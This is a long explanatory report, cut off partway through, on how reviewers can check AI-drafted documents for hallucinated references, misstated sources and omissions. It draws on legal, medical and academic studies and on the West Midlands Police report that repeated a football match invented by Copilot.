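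arXiv announced its penalty in May 2026. Authors face a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check an LLM's output, and hallucinated references count as such evidence. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave the reason in a post that 404 Media quotes: "this means we can't trust anything in the paper." Dietterich's announcement also said that banned authors would afterwards need a peer-reviewed venue to accept their work before arXiv would take it. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later told CERN Courier (2026) that this would apply in some cases, typically for three submissions.

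The high standard of evidence protects authors whose references merely look odd to software. It probably also lets many corrupted citations go unpunished, because a wrong year or a missing co-author could be a human error. Research-integrity experts quoted in *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (Times Higher Education, 2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that detection tools exist but take a lot of work to test and install, and soon go out of date.

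It is too early to know whether these rules have changed what authors submit. ICLR and ACL have reported what they did about false references, but their reports don't show that the number has fallen. There is some evidence that screening stops false references from being published. Joe Shockman, the chief executive of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that the company's tool flags roughly ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. His company sells the tool, though, and not every flag is correct. Zhao and colleagues found that most hallucinated citations in preprints survived publication, which seems to conflict with Shockman's claim, but their sample left out papers that journals had rejected over their references.

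### Real sources, false claims

A reference passes the existence check if all its details match a real work, even if that work doesn't support the claim it is cited for. The check therefore misses misstated sources, invented quotations from real works, and claims that cite no source. In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two attorneys whose briefs contained nonexistent cases, misattributed quotations and gross misrepresentations of real cases. Checking that every case existed would have exposed only the nonexistent ones.

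In March 2026, a judge in North Carolina ordered leaders of a US attorney's office to explain a government brief. The other side had accused the prosecutor who signed it of inventing quotations and misstating what several cases decided, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Prosecutor Used Fabricated Quotes in Court Filing*. Checking only that those cases existed would not have caught either kind of error.

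A partial correction can make such errors harder to find. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a lawyer learned that a brief contained fabricated quotations. The lawyer removed the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. A reviewer could then no longer catch the error by searching the cited decision for the quoted words, and had to read the decision instead.

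## How can a reviewer tell whether a source supports a claim?

A reviewer needs a support check to catch false claims about real sources, like those left in the *Leiske* brief. In a support check, the reviewer reads the relevant passage of the source and judges whether it supports the claim. Two careful people can disagree about the result, so it helps to define support first.

### What counts as support

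*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines when an AI-written statement is "attributable" to the passage or passages offered as evidence. It is attributable if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the evidence and *s* is the statement. The definition also includes the time at which someone reads the statement, because some statements are true only at certain times. For example, "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" became true only in late 2016.

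Most sentences in a report depend on the ones before them. A reviewer can't test "He was 25 years old" without knowing who "he" was and what time the sentence refers to. The full definition therefore applies the test to a version of the sentence that has the same meaning but can be understood on its own, such as "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A sentence that is too unclear to rewrite this way fails the test.

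A source can support a claim without stating it outright. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date as February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim about his age. Other inferences are less certain. A passage that gives the lengths of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these are the three films and assumes that the figures are for the cinema versions.

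A false claim passes the test if the cited page makes the same false claim, so a reviewer has to judge the quality of the source separately. The test is otherwise strict. Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to fail any text that left out important context or changed even slight details.

### The check, step by step

1. Rewrite the sentence so that it stands alone, then split it into separate claims.
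2. Find the exact passage for each claim and note the page or paragraph.
3. Compare the claim with the passage, including who did what, to whom, how much and under what conditions.
4. Record the claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or not found.

Rashkin and colleagues asked only for a yes or no on the whole text, which is enough for scoring a model, but someone correcting a draft needs to know which part failed and how. AttrScore, a method for evaluating AI citations, gives more detailed verdicts. According to *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), it has separate labels for claims that go beyond the source and claims that contradict it.

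A sentence in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026), a paper on AI errors in law, shows why the splitting matters. The sentence cites *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) for the claim that Magesh, Surani and colleagues evaluated legal AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, as well as GPT-4, and found fabricated citations in 17–33% of responses.

| Claim | What the source reports | Verdict |
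|---|---|---|
| The study covered LexisNexis, Thomson Reuters and GPT-4 | The same | Supported |
| The rate was 17–33% | True of the two companies' tools, but GPT-4's rate was higher | Partly supported |
| The rate counts fabricated citations | It counts answers that are false or that cite a source for something it doesn't support | Contradicted |

The study is real and contains the numbers, so a reviewer who searched it for "17%" would probably have approved the sentence. But many of the errors Magesh and colleagues document involve real cases, not invented ones. The next sentence in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* says that a study by Dahl and colleagues extends this one, but Magesh and colleagues refer to the Dahl study as previous work.

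A reviewer should look for the supporting passage in the section that reports the result and its limits, because a draft that matches the abstract can still overstate the paper. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that in some fields, an LLM interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion. The study tested one model on a small set of journals.

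"Not found" should mean that the reviewer searched the source and found no support for the claim, which is weaker than showing that the source contradicts it. In a 200-page report, the evidence may be in a table that uses different words from the claim. The reviewer should therefore record where they looked.

For a direct quotation, the reviewer should search the source for the exact words, then check who said them and read the text around them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists evaluated AI-written reviews of research papers. One scientist found that Gemini 3.0 had misquoted a paper's author and then criticised the author for the misquoted claim. Someone who checked only whether the criticism was reasonable could have missed the misquotation.

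### Differences to look for

A misstatement of a source usually keeps the right subject and much of the original wording, so it helps to know which changes to look for. Most of the medical examples below come from *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), which compared AI summaries with the original papers. The legal examples come from Magesh and colleagues. The altered number comes from an experiment in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), in which the researchers had a model falsify it.

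| Change | Source | AI version |
|---|---|---|
| A correlation becomes a cause | Each extra healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes | Each extra healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk |
| A narrow sample becomes general | Aspirin led to more blood clots than enoxaparin after joint replacement for osteoarthritis | Enoxaparin works better than aspirin after joint replacement |
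| A condition disappears | Dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks, at two stated doses | Dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" |
| A number or unit changes | Feeding predators elsewhere raised the number of chicks per hen by 130% | It raised breeding success by 35% |
| A finding becomes advice | A safe procedure that doctors "could" perform successfully | A "safe and effective treatment option" |
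| A party's position becomes the court's | A games company announced that it would recognise players' intellectual property | The court recognised it |
| A ruling becomes its opposite | An appeal court overturned a finding that a restriction was unenforceable | The court found it potentially unenforceable |

Peters and Chin-Yee classify the diabetes example as a change from past to present tense, but the change from "associated with" to "lowers" is more serious. One sentence can contain several of these changes, so a reviewer who finds one should check for others.

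People drop a source's conditions too, sometimes with serious results. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a short 1980 letter, which reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who took narcotics and had no history of addiction. Later papers often cited it as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 analysis found that fewer than 20% of the citations acknowledged that the letter covered only hospital patients.

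With legal sources, a reviewer also needs to check whether a later ruling has overturned an earlier one. The LexisNexis tool described a case called *Arturo D.* as good law and supported this by citing *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overturned it.

### How common are these errors?

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues put 202 legal questions to each of three AI tools that searched legal databases before answering. The LexisNexis tool and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading answers to more than one in six questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research did so for one in three.

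The researchers call an answer "misgrounded" if it is correct but cites a source that doesn't support it. For example, an answer would be misgrounded if it said that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage and cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The researchers consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

These rates combine misgrounded answers with incorrect ones, so they don't show how often the tools misstated a source. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for LexisNexis and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI, so they had more chances to contain an error. LexisNexis has released a newer version since the test. The study is therefore better evidence of what these errors look like than of how often they occur today.

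Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries by ten models. They marked a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category of people or things without a number, used the present tense for a result, or recommended an action. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. In summaries of the same abstracts by ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 and DeepSeek, the count ranged from 46 to 93, depending on the model and the prompt. For three versions of Claude, it ranged from 19 to 40.

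Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception, with 24 broad summaries under that instruction and 31 without it. A team can't assume that a prompt asking for accuracy will fix the problem.

The measure is very sensitive to tense. For every older model and prompt in the detailed results, the number of summaries that overgeneralised equals the number that moved from past to present tense. Many readers would not mind if "did not increase" became "does not increase". Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the broader conclusions were justified. The headline figures probably far overstate how many summaries would mislead a reader.

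Their comparison with human writers also needs careful reading. They report that LLM summaries of full articles were nearly five times more likely to contain broad conclusions than experts' summaries of the same articles. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, which doesn't mean the rate was five times as high. If 40% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the LLM rate at 76%, less than double. A draft that reported "five times as many" would be treating the odds ratio as a ratio of rates.

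Newer models still overstate what papers contain. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied 40 research questions taken from newly accepted papers. In 43 cases, a model said an earlier paper answered the question completely or in all but one main part. In 34 of these, the paper was much further from answering it. When the models checked each paper separately, they rejected 31 of those 34 claims, so they could recognise most of these errors.

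This is a small sample of one kind of claim. Zyskind made a larger set of questions by altering ones that published papers had answered. Of 138 wrong claims about heavily altered questions, 109 were about the paper that had answered the original question. This suggests that a reviewer should be especially careful when a draft describes a source as addressing almost exactly the same question.

### How GAO checks every sentence

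In January 2019, the US Government Accountability Office described how it checks the support for every sentence in its reports. The team writing a report must link each sentence to the evidence for it, which is called indexing. In the next step, called referencing, an analyst who didn't work on the report opens each link, judges whether the evidence is sufficient and credible, and passes or fails the sentence.

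GAO carries out internal quality reviews every year, and every three years a group of international auditors examines its records and assesses how well staff did the indexing and referencing.

This method avoids several of the problems in the Deloitte case. The writers have to find the evidence, one named person has to judge it, and a missing link shows that someone skipped a step. The description is several years old, so details may have changed. It gives no cost, only a note that the process can take some time, and no count of the errors that referencing catches. Without those figures, it is hard to know whether the method would be worth the expense for a less important document.

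Academic reviewers get much less guidance. Fang and colleagues examined the 2026 reviewer guidelines of six conferences in AI and human-computer interaction. None of the guidelines explained how to assess whether a citation supports its claim. Only ICLR encouraged reviewers to look up citations, and it did not specify how many. The 12 reviewers Fang's team interviewed checked citations selectively, much like those in the *GhostCite* survey.

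### How often do trained checkers disagree?

Several studies had two or more people independently judge the same items. They include *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which traced errors through AI research systems, and *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), which reviewed earlier studies of human errors. Kappa and alpha in the table measure agreement between the judges, allowing for chance. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

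| Study | What people judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Whether a source fully supports an AI-written text | 88–92%, alpha 0.69–0.79 |
| Magesh and colleagues | Whether a legal answer is accurate, incomplete or hallucinated | 85.4%, kappa 0.77 |
| Hirsch and colleagues | Which of six labels fits a cited sentence | Kappa 0.71 |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Whether a conclusion is broad or restricted | Kappa 0.79–0.95 |
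| Jergas and Baethge | Whether a medical paper misstates its source | Average kappa 0.76 |

In the studies that report percentages, trained people disagreed on roughly 8% to 15% of judgments. Agreement was weaker on minor errors. Jergas and Baethge found only one study that measured it separately from agreement on major errors, and its kappa was just 0.26. A second reviewer will therefore probably agree that a source is irrelevant or contradicts the claim, but may well disagree about whether a missing qualification matters.

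Raters who agree with each other can also be wrong. Rashkin and colleagues had two experts judge 50 summaries and 50 answers to questions. The raters matched the experts on 86% of judgments about summaries and 78% about answers, and the experts tended to be stricter. Some disagreements arose when the answer gave a full name, such as John Adams, and the source gave only the surname.

The raters in that study were full-time staff trained for the task. They first rated a pilot set of 50 to 100 examples and had to justify each rating in writing, and the researchers used the results to clarify the instructions. On a smaller scale, an organisation could have two reviewers check the same 20 claims and discuss their differences before dividing up the rest.

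Practice also made the raters faster. Their average time fell from 137 to 73 seconds for an answer in a conversation and from 308 to 264 seconds for a news summary. At the faster speeds, 100 answers would take about two hours and 100 summaries just over seven. The raters had the source on screen, so a reviewer who has to find each source and passage will need longer.

### Do attached passages make checking easier?

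An LLM could save reviewers some of that searching by attaching the supporting passage to each claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that AI research agents should have to provide links of this kind. An agent can write a report in minutes, but a careful reader then has to work out which passage supports which sentence. They call an agent auditable only if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them. They propose four measures:

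- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims that a reviewer can trace all the way back to a source.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of claim-and-source pairs in which the source supports the claim strongly enough to pass a set threshold.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, given the claim, its trail of evidence and the sources.

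A report can do well on coverage and badly on soundness if every claim has a link but the linked passages don't support the claims. Onweller and colleagues found something close to this when they tested cited reports.

Rasheed and colleagues argue that even if better models produce entirely correct reports, users will still need to know which source supports each claim. This is persuasive, since a reviewer can't tell that a report is correct without checking it. Their standard for how much effort verification should take is less clear. If an agent generates a report in ten minutes, no person could verify it in much less time. The standard makes more sense if verification time is compared with the time a person would need to do the research.

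They also suggest estimating audit effort automatically by counting the steps and sources behind each claim. This could be misleading, because one long court decision may take longer to check than five short news stories. Their article is a position paper, so evidence on whether attached passages help reviewers has to come from elsewhere.

Irons and colleagues tested this with 162 members of the US public. Each person judged 15 AI-generated answers about articles on wildlife conservation, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third had an AI explanation of the answer.

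| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgments that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| AI answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated from the rows above) | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |

The groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly, but the share of errors they caught differed widely. People with an AI explanation accepted nearly everything, so they did well on the correct answers but missed about six in ten errors, compared with about one in four for people who had the article. The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time without making people miss more errors, but they led people to reject more correct answers.

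The explanations may have been unusually persuasive because the researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Many of the errors were also fairly obvious, such as placing a Scottish study in Canada. For answers that required a list or a summary, people did best with the full article, although its advantage over the three paragraphs could have been due to chance. Professional reviewers may behave differently from paid volunteers.

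Other experiments mostly found that passages help. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged claims correctly 59% of the time with no evidence and 73% of the time with retrieved passages, which took them about two and a half minutes per claim. With ChatGPT explanations, they were correct 74% of the time and took one minute per claim, but the explanations did not help when they were "convincingly wrong", as the paper's full title puts it.

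*Traceable Text* (2024) reports that linking each phrase of an AI summary to the matching source passage made readers faster and more accurate, especially when the summary contained hallucinations. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the supporting facts cut checking time by nearly 25%. Faster checking helps little if the highlights make people miss errors, and earlier research cited in the paper found that poor highlights reduce accuracy.

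Even so, checking can use up the time that AI saves in drafting. In a pilot described in *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians rated AI-drafted reports on 24 cases about as good as their own work, but they didn't report significant time savings, because they still had to verify everything.

### When the passage itself misleads

The paragraphs in Irons and colleagues' main comparison came from a keyword search that was not used to write the answers. In an ordinary AI draft, the model that makes a claim may also choose the evidence for it, and a genuine passage can mislead when taken out of context.

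In the games company example, the court's sentence began by saying that the company, Linden, had announced the policy. If a model attached only the words "recognize participants' full intellectual property protection", the passage would match the decision word for word and seem to confirm that the court had taken this position.

Hirsch and colleagues had an LLM judge whether passages that AI research systems had copied from web pages still meant the same thing out of context. It judged that the meaning had changed in 3.8% of 189 passages from one system and 6.4% of 110 from another. Paraphrases can be less reliable than copied passages. When the first system combined several pages in its own words, 62% of the sentences had a mistake in the content or the citations.

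The researchers then gave the report-writing agents the copied passages instead of another agent's notes, and told them not to use uncited information. With both changes, the share of claims that their citations supported rose by 5%. But the researchers' test for missing context would not catch an accurate but one-sided passage, such as a sentence on a drug's benefits from a paper that later reports serious harm.

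*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) tested ways of making models cite specific passages and found that the models identified evidence better, but the passages matched the claims less closely.

An attached passage is therefore most useful as a link that opens the source at the right place, so that the reviewer can read the surrounding paragraphs. With a court decision, the reviewer should also read the outcome. The LexisNexis tool cited *Byrd v. State* for a Missouri law that made it a crime to sleep on state land without permission. The decision describes that law, but the court struck it down.

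## How are unsourced claims and omissions found?

Opening every citation and reading around the cited passage doesn't catch unsourced claims, which have no citation to open, or omissions, which have no sentence to check. A draft could pass a support check on all forty of its references and still contain a dozen statements that nobody looked up, or leave out the one trial that disagrees with the rest. Reviewers can find unsourced claims by going through every sentence of the draft, not just those with citations. To find omissions, they have to start from the sources instead of the draft.

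### Marking every factual statement

1. Mark every statement that could turn out to be false, including those in the summary, headings, captions and recommendations.
2. Beside each one, write the source it came from, in enough detail for a colleague to open it.
3. If a statement has no source because it is somebody's estimate or opinion, label it as one in the text, and add whose it is and what it rests on.
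4. Delete whatever is left.

Headings and recommendations can contain claims, but they are easy to skip because they don't look like claims. The heading "Growing demand for home care" includes the claim that demand is growing, and a recommendation to "extend the successful pilot" depends on the claim that the pilot worked. A sentence in the summary needs only a reference to the paragraph that supports it, as long as its claim is no stronger than the paragraph's.

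The third step can become a loophole for unsourced factual claims. Whether a city should build a tram is a matter of judgement, but the number of people who ride its buses is a fact that needs a source, even if the draft puts "we believe" in front of it.

GAO's indexing works in much the same way, but its writers should already know where each sentence came from. Someone who has pasted in an AI draft may not know, so finding a source can mean doing the research from scratch, and deleting the sentence will often be quicker.

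Reviewers will also want to exempt common knowledge, such as Paris being in France, from needing a source. The exemption should be narrow because people rarely question dull background sentences, and one such sentence helped to embarrass a British police force in front of Parliament.

### A football match that never took place

In October 2025, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group for sports grounds decided that no away fans should attend Aston Villa's match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. West Midlands Police had recommended this. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to set out their information and intelligence in writing.

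In *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026), then head of the police inspectorate, lists eight inaccuracies in the West Midlands Police report justifying the Maccabi ban. The first is a statement that Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, a match that never took place. The force's chief constable, Craig Guildford, told MPs that the document was "eight or nine pages long", according to The JC's *West Midlands Police accused of using AI in report justifying Maccabi ban*. At that length, one person could probably have checked where every sentence came from in a day or two.

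In a letter to MPs, Guildford (2026) traced the false match to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The force's intelligence manager used Copilot on 5 September to search for Maccabi's last UK match, then emailed the result to the silver commander, the officer who planned the operation. The silver commander noted the match in the plan. On 17 September, the intelligence manager presented it at a meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy. It then went into the report, dated 23 October.

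By then, an email, a plan and a briefing all contained the false match. A reviewer who asked for a source and accepted the silver commander's plan would have approved the sentence. Reviewers therefore need to trace a claim to its original source outside the organisation. Here that source was a chatbot's answer, which a reviewer could have disproved in minutes by checking a list of West Ham's fixtures.

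The force could also have truthfully reported that an officer had checked the national football policing system and found nothing on Maccabi, which would have been more useful. The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), from a hearing on 6 January, records this check. Mark Roberts, the national lead for football policing, explained that the club had played in the country but the system held no record of any incidents. As MPs pointed out at the hearing, that was arguably the answer the risk assessment needed.

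At the same hearing, Guildford told MPs that the false match came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. He had earlier blamed "social media scraping". He learned that the match came from Copilot only on 9 January, eleven weeks after the force wrote the report. If the force had noted the source beside the sentence, he would not have given Parliament two wrong answers.

Several people and bodies could have caught the error. The details below come from Cooke and from the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026).

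| Possible reviewer | What happened |
|---|---|
| The force's most senior level | Apparently approved the report |
| Intelligence bronze commander, who collates and assesses intelligence | Took no part in preparing the report |
| UK Football Policing Unit | Finished a peer review of the force's intelligence and decisions on 21 October, two days before the date on the report |
| Safety advisory group | Received the report, but did not challenge the police's evidence enough, in the committee's view |
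| Police and Crime Commissioner, who holds the force to account | Reviewed documents after the ban and raised no concerns about the evidence in a letter of 20 November |

Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated all its material, partly because some of it bypassed the intelligence staff. Sending everything through those staff might still not have removed the West Ham sentence, because their own manager had supplied it. The advisory group's members were reluctant to second-guess the police, but they could have asked for the source of a football result without policing expertise.

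The false match probably had little influence on the ban. The group made its decision on 16 October, before the written report existed, and Cooke found that the police's spoken briefing that day did not contain the report's new inaccuracies. But the chair intended to use the report to reconsider the decision from scratch, and some of the report's other errors were more damaging.

The report stated, for example, that Maccabi fans in Amsterdam had thrown "innocent members of the public into the river". According to the Dutch police and official Dutch reports, a Maccabi supporter was thrown into a canal, apparently by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The force had those reports, so a support check would have caught the error. Cooke blames AI only for the West Ham sentence, but the Home Affairs Committee saw confidential evidence that some of the Amsterdam claims also came from Copilot.

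Another sentence gave the number of Dutch officers on duty over several days as 5,000. Guildford told MPs that this was the force's own professional assumption. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 officers and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with an Israeli national team match in Paris. The figure needed either a label as an estimate, if Guildford was right, or a correction, if the Dutch were. Asking for its source would have raised the question in both cases.

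The inspectorate's full report, published in September 2026, recommends that members of safety advisory groups declare where they have used AI and always have a person verify AI-generated material, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026). A duty to declare would have helped little here, because the use of Copilot was apparently unauthorised and senior officers didn't know about it at first. Asking for the source of each sentence works even when nobody admits to using AI.

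The police conduct watchdog, the IOPC, announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and the staff member accused of sourcing false information from AI searches. It had made no findings against them at that time.

### Starting from the sources

In the reverse check, which is for finding omissions, the reviewer starts with a source and lists what a reader would need to know from it, such as exceptions, contrary findings and how uncertain the result is. The reviewer then looks for each item in the draft. The order matters because readers can't tell from a smooth summary what it leaves out. In Allwood's study, students checking their own mathematics caught none of the steps they had skipped.

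For a drug trial, the list might include who could not take part, how many people dropped out, the side effects, and any group of patients the drug didn't help. The reviewer marks each item as present, weakened or missing, and the writer then adds the missing ones or gives a reason for leaving them out.

The list can't include everything, or the summary would be as long as the source. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written instructions for patients leaving hospital, defines an omission as missing information that was in the reference text, is clinically important, and is necessary for safe and effective care. Two reviewers may still disagree about what is necessary. The researchers did not try to estimate how common omissions were, because such errors are hard to label reliably.

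A reverse check on the Birmingham report would have started with the police's own intelligence. In early September, the force received high-confidence intelligence of calls among some local people to "arm themselves" before the match. Any list of the main points in that intelligence would therefore have put the danger to the away fans near the top. But the Home Affairs Committee found that the evidence the police gave the advisory group focused heavily on the danger from those fans.

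Some omissions are deliberate. When the police announced the ban, their press release left out the risk to Maccabi fans and the likelihood of protests. They told inspectors they did this to avoid raising tension in the community. A reverse check can't show whether the reason was good, but it makes somebody state it before publication.

The check also can't recover information that nobody collected. Cooke noted that West Midlands Police seem to have consulted only the Dutch police, although Maccabi had played more recently in other countries. A list drawn from the force's files would have missed anything that police in those countries knew. A reviewer should also ask who else would know about the subject, and run at least one search for evidence against the draft's conclusion.

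### How often do AI summaries leave things out?

Most of the measurements come from medicine, where researchers can compare a summary with the full record. In one of the largest studies, Asgari and colleagues (2025) had clinicians examine 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes, produced under 18 experimental set-ups. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45% from the study. Asgari and colleagues judged 44% of the hallucinations significant, meaning the errors could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment.

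These rates look low partly because they are per sentence. If notes have 30 sentences, each with a 1.47% chance of containing an invention, about a third of notes will contain at least one. The omission rate is harder to interpret because a missing fact has no sentence in the note. The natural way to calculate it is to divide the number of omissions by the number of sentences spoken in the consultation, which is usually much larger than the number in the note. If Asgari and colleagues did that, a typical note had well over twice as many omissions as inventions.

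Their hallucination rate is also the lowest that *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, gives for the field; the highest is 61.6%. The checklist also cites a review of 30 such studies, of which only two tested a model on data from an outside institution and only one analysed the risks to patients. A hospital can't assume that its own notes will have the error rate reported in a published study.

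| What the AI wrote | Inventions | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes (Asgari and colleagues) | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Stroke treatment recommendations, single model | 33.6% | 38.5% |
| Stroke treatment recommendations, several models working together | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| Rehabilitation discharge summaries, Japan | 19 in total | 1 in total |

The stroke figures come from *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*. They are much higher than the others, but recommending a treatment takes more reasoning than summarising a record, so they are weak evidence about summaries.

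In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, doctors using an AI summary tool built into their record system also reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. The ten doctors submitted 147 sets of comments, most of which were positive. One hallucination changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". The study probably undercounts omissions, because a doctor can report a gap only after noticing it.

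The Japanese hospital is the exception. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* reports 19 hallucinations, ten of them major, and only one omission. The tool may have been unusually thorough, or the raters may have looked less hard for omissions. How raters check makes a large difference to what they find. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a doctor scored each AI-written summary while listening to the consultation recording and taking notes, which is close to a reverse check. All the products tested made errors, though some made far fewer than others.

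It is less clear which kind of error does more harm. In Williams and colleagues' comparison of discharge summaries, nearly all the most dangerous errors were omissions. But *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, which covers 100 emergency visits, found that individual errors of any kind had, on average, little potential for harm. It also found that types of error may cluster in different parts of a summary, so a reviewer who reads only the opening closely could miss most errors of one type.

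Doctors also leave things out of their notes. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, completeness was the physicians' weakest score, at 4.16 out of 5, compared with 4.00 for the AI. The AI did badly more often, scoring 2 out of 5 for completeness in 8% of ratings, compared with 2% for the physicians.

### What a completeness item can still do

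Ordinary checklist items are worth keeping for catching missing sections, but they are little use when something is missing from a section that looks complete. The one omission at the Japanese hospital was in the section of a stroke patient's summary that covers other illnesses. A reviewer who checked only whether the summary had that section would probably have missed the omission.

Checklist items work better when they are more specific. "Other illnesses: included?" could become "Does every current illness in the patient's record appear here, and if not, why not?" The reviewer has to open the record to answer that. A team that writes the same kind of document every week can do one careful reverse check, turn the results into specific items and reuse those items. A one-off document such as the Birmingham report needs its own list, because nobody has yet worked out which exceptions matter.

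## Can software or another AI do the checking?

Reading every cited passage and listing what each source contains is slow, so a team that used an AI to save time on drafting will be tempted to use one for checking too. Software already looks up references reasonably well, but judging whether a source supports a claim is harder to automate because it requires understanding both.

### How an automated support checker works

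Most of these checkers go through roughly the same steps as a human reviewer:

1. Split the draft into separate claims and pair each one with its citation.
2. Fetch the cited source and find the passages that bear on the claim.
3. Give a model the claim and the passages, and ask whether they support it.
4. Report a verdict, ideally with the passage attached.

Mistakes in the first two steps can look like faults in the draft. If the program pairs a sentence with the wrong footnote or reads only the start of a long source, it may report a sound claim as unsupported. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) warns that cutting passages to a fixed length makes the share of unsupported claims look several times higher than it is.

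The checker that Hirsch and colleagues used to trace errors through AI research systems prompts a model to copy out every passage that supports a sentence. As a useful safeguard, it rejects any passage that doesn't appear word for word in the source. It then checks whether the remaining passages together support the sentence. On 50 sentences, its verdicts matched people's final labels 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, slightly below the 0.71 between two people.

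### SourceCheckup

In an early large test, four Stanford researchers built SourceCheckup, a checker for medical answers. They describe the preprint version in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024). SourceCheckup writes medical questions, collects a model's answers and sources, and splits each answer into statements. For each statement, GPT-4 then judges whether at least one of the answer's sources supports it.

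The researchers asked five models 1,200 questions and got more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. They based the questions on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice.

The best system, GPT-4 with web search, gave no supporting source for about 30% of its statements. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. The other four models did worse, and Gemini Pro fully supported only about 10% of its answers. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but it cited a source that covered only biphasic ones, which use lower currents.

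Doctors also reviewed hundreds of the statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but a consensus is easier to agree with than any one doctor because it evens out individual quirks. We also can't tell from the agreement rate whether GPT-4 tended to pass bad claims or reject good ones, and GPT-4 was grading some of its own answers.

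### Misses and false alarms in 2026

A checker that passes a claim the source doesn't support has made a miss. If it flags a claim that the source does support, it has raised a false alarm. (Papers use "false positive" for either one, so it is worth checking which they mean.)

The best results of 2026 come from *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which gave seven models the full text of New York Court of Appeals decisions and short claims about them. Some of the 3,396 claims were accurate, and others had been altered. Some alterations reversed the outcome or credited the majority's ruling to a dissenting judge, while others added a detail that was not in the decision.

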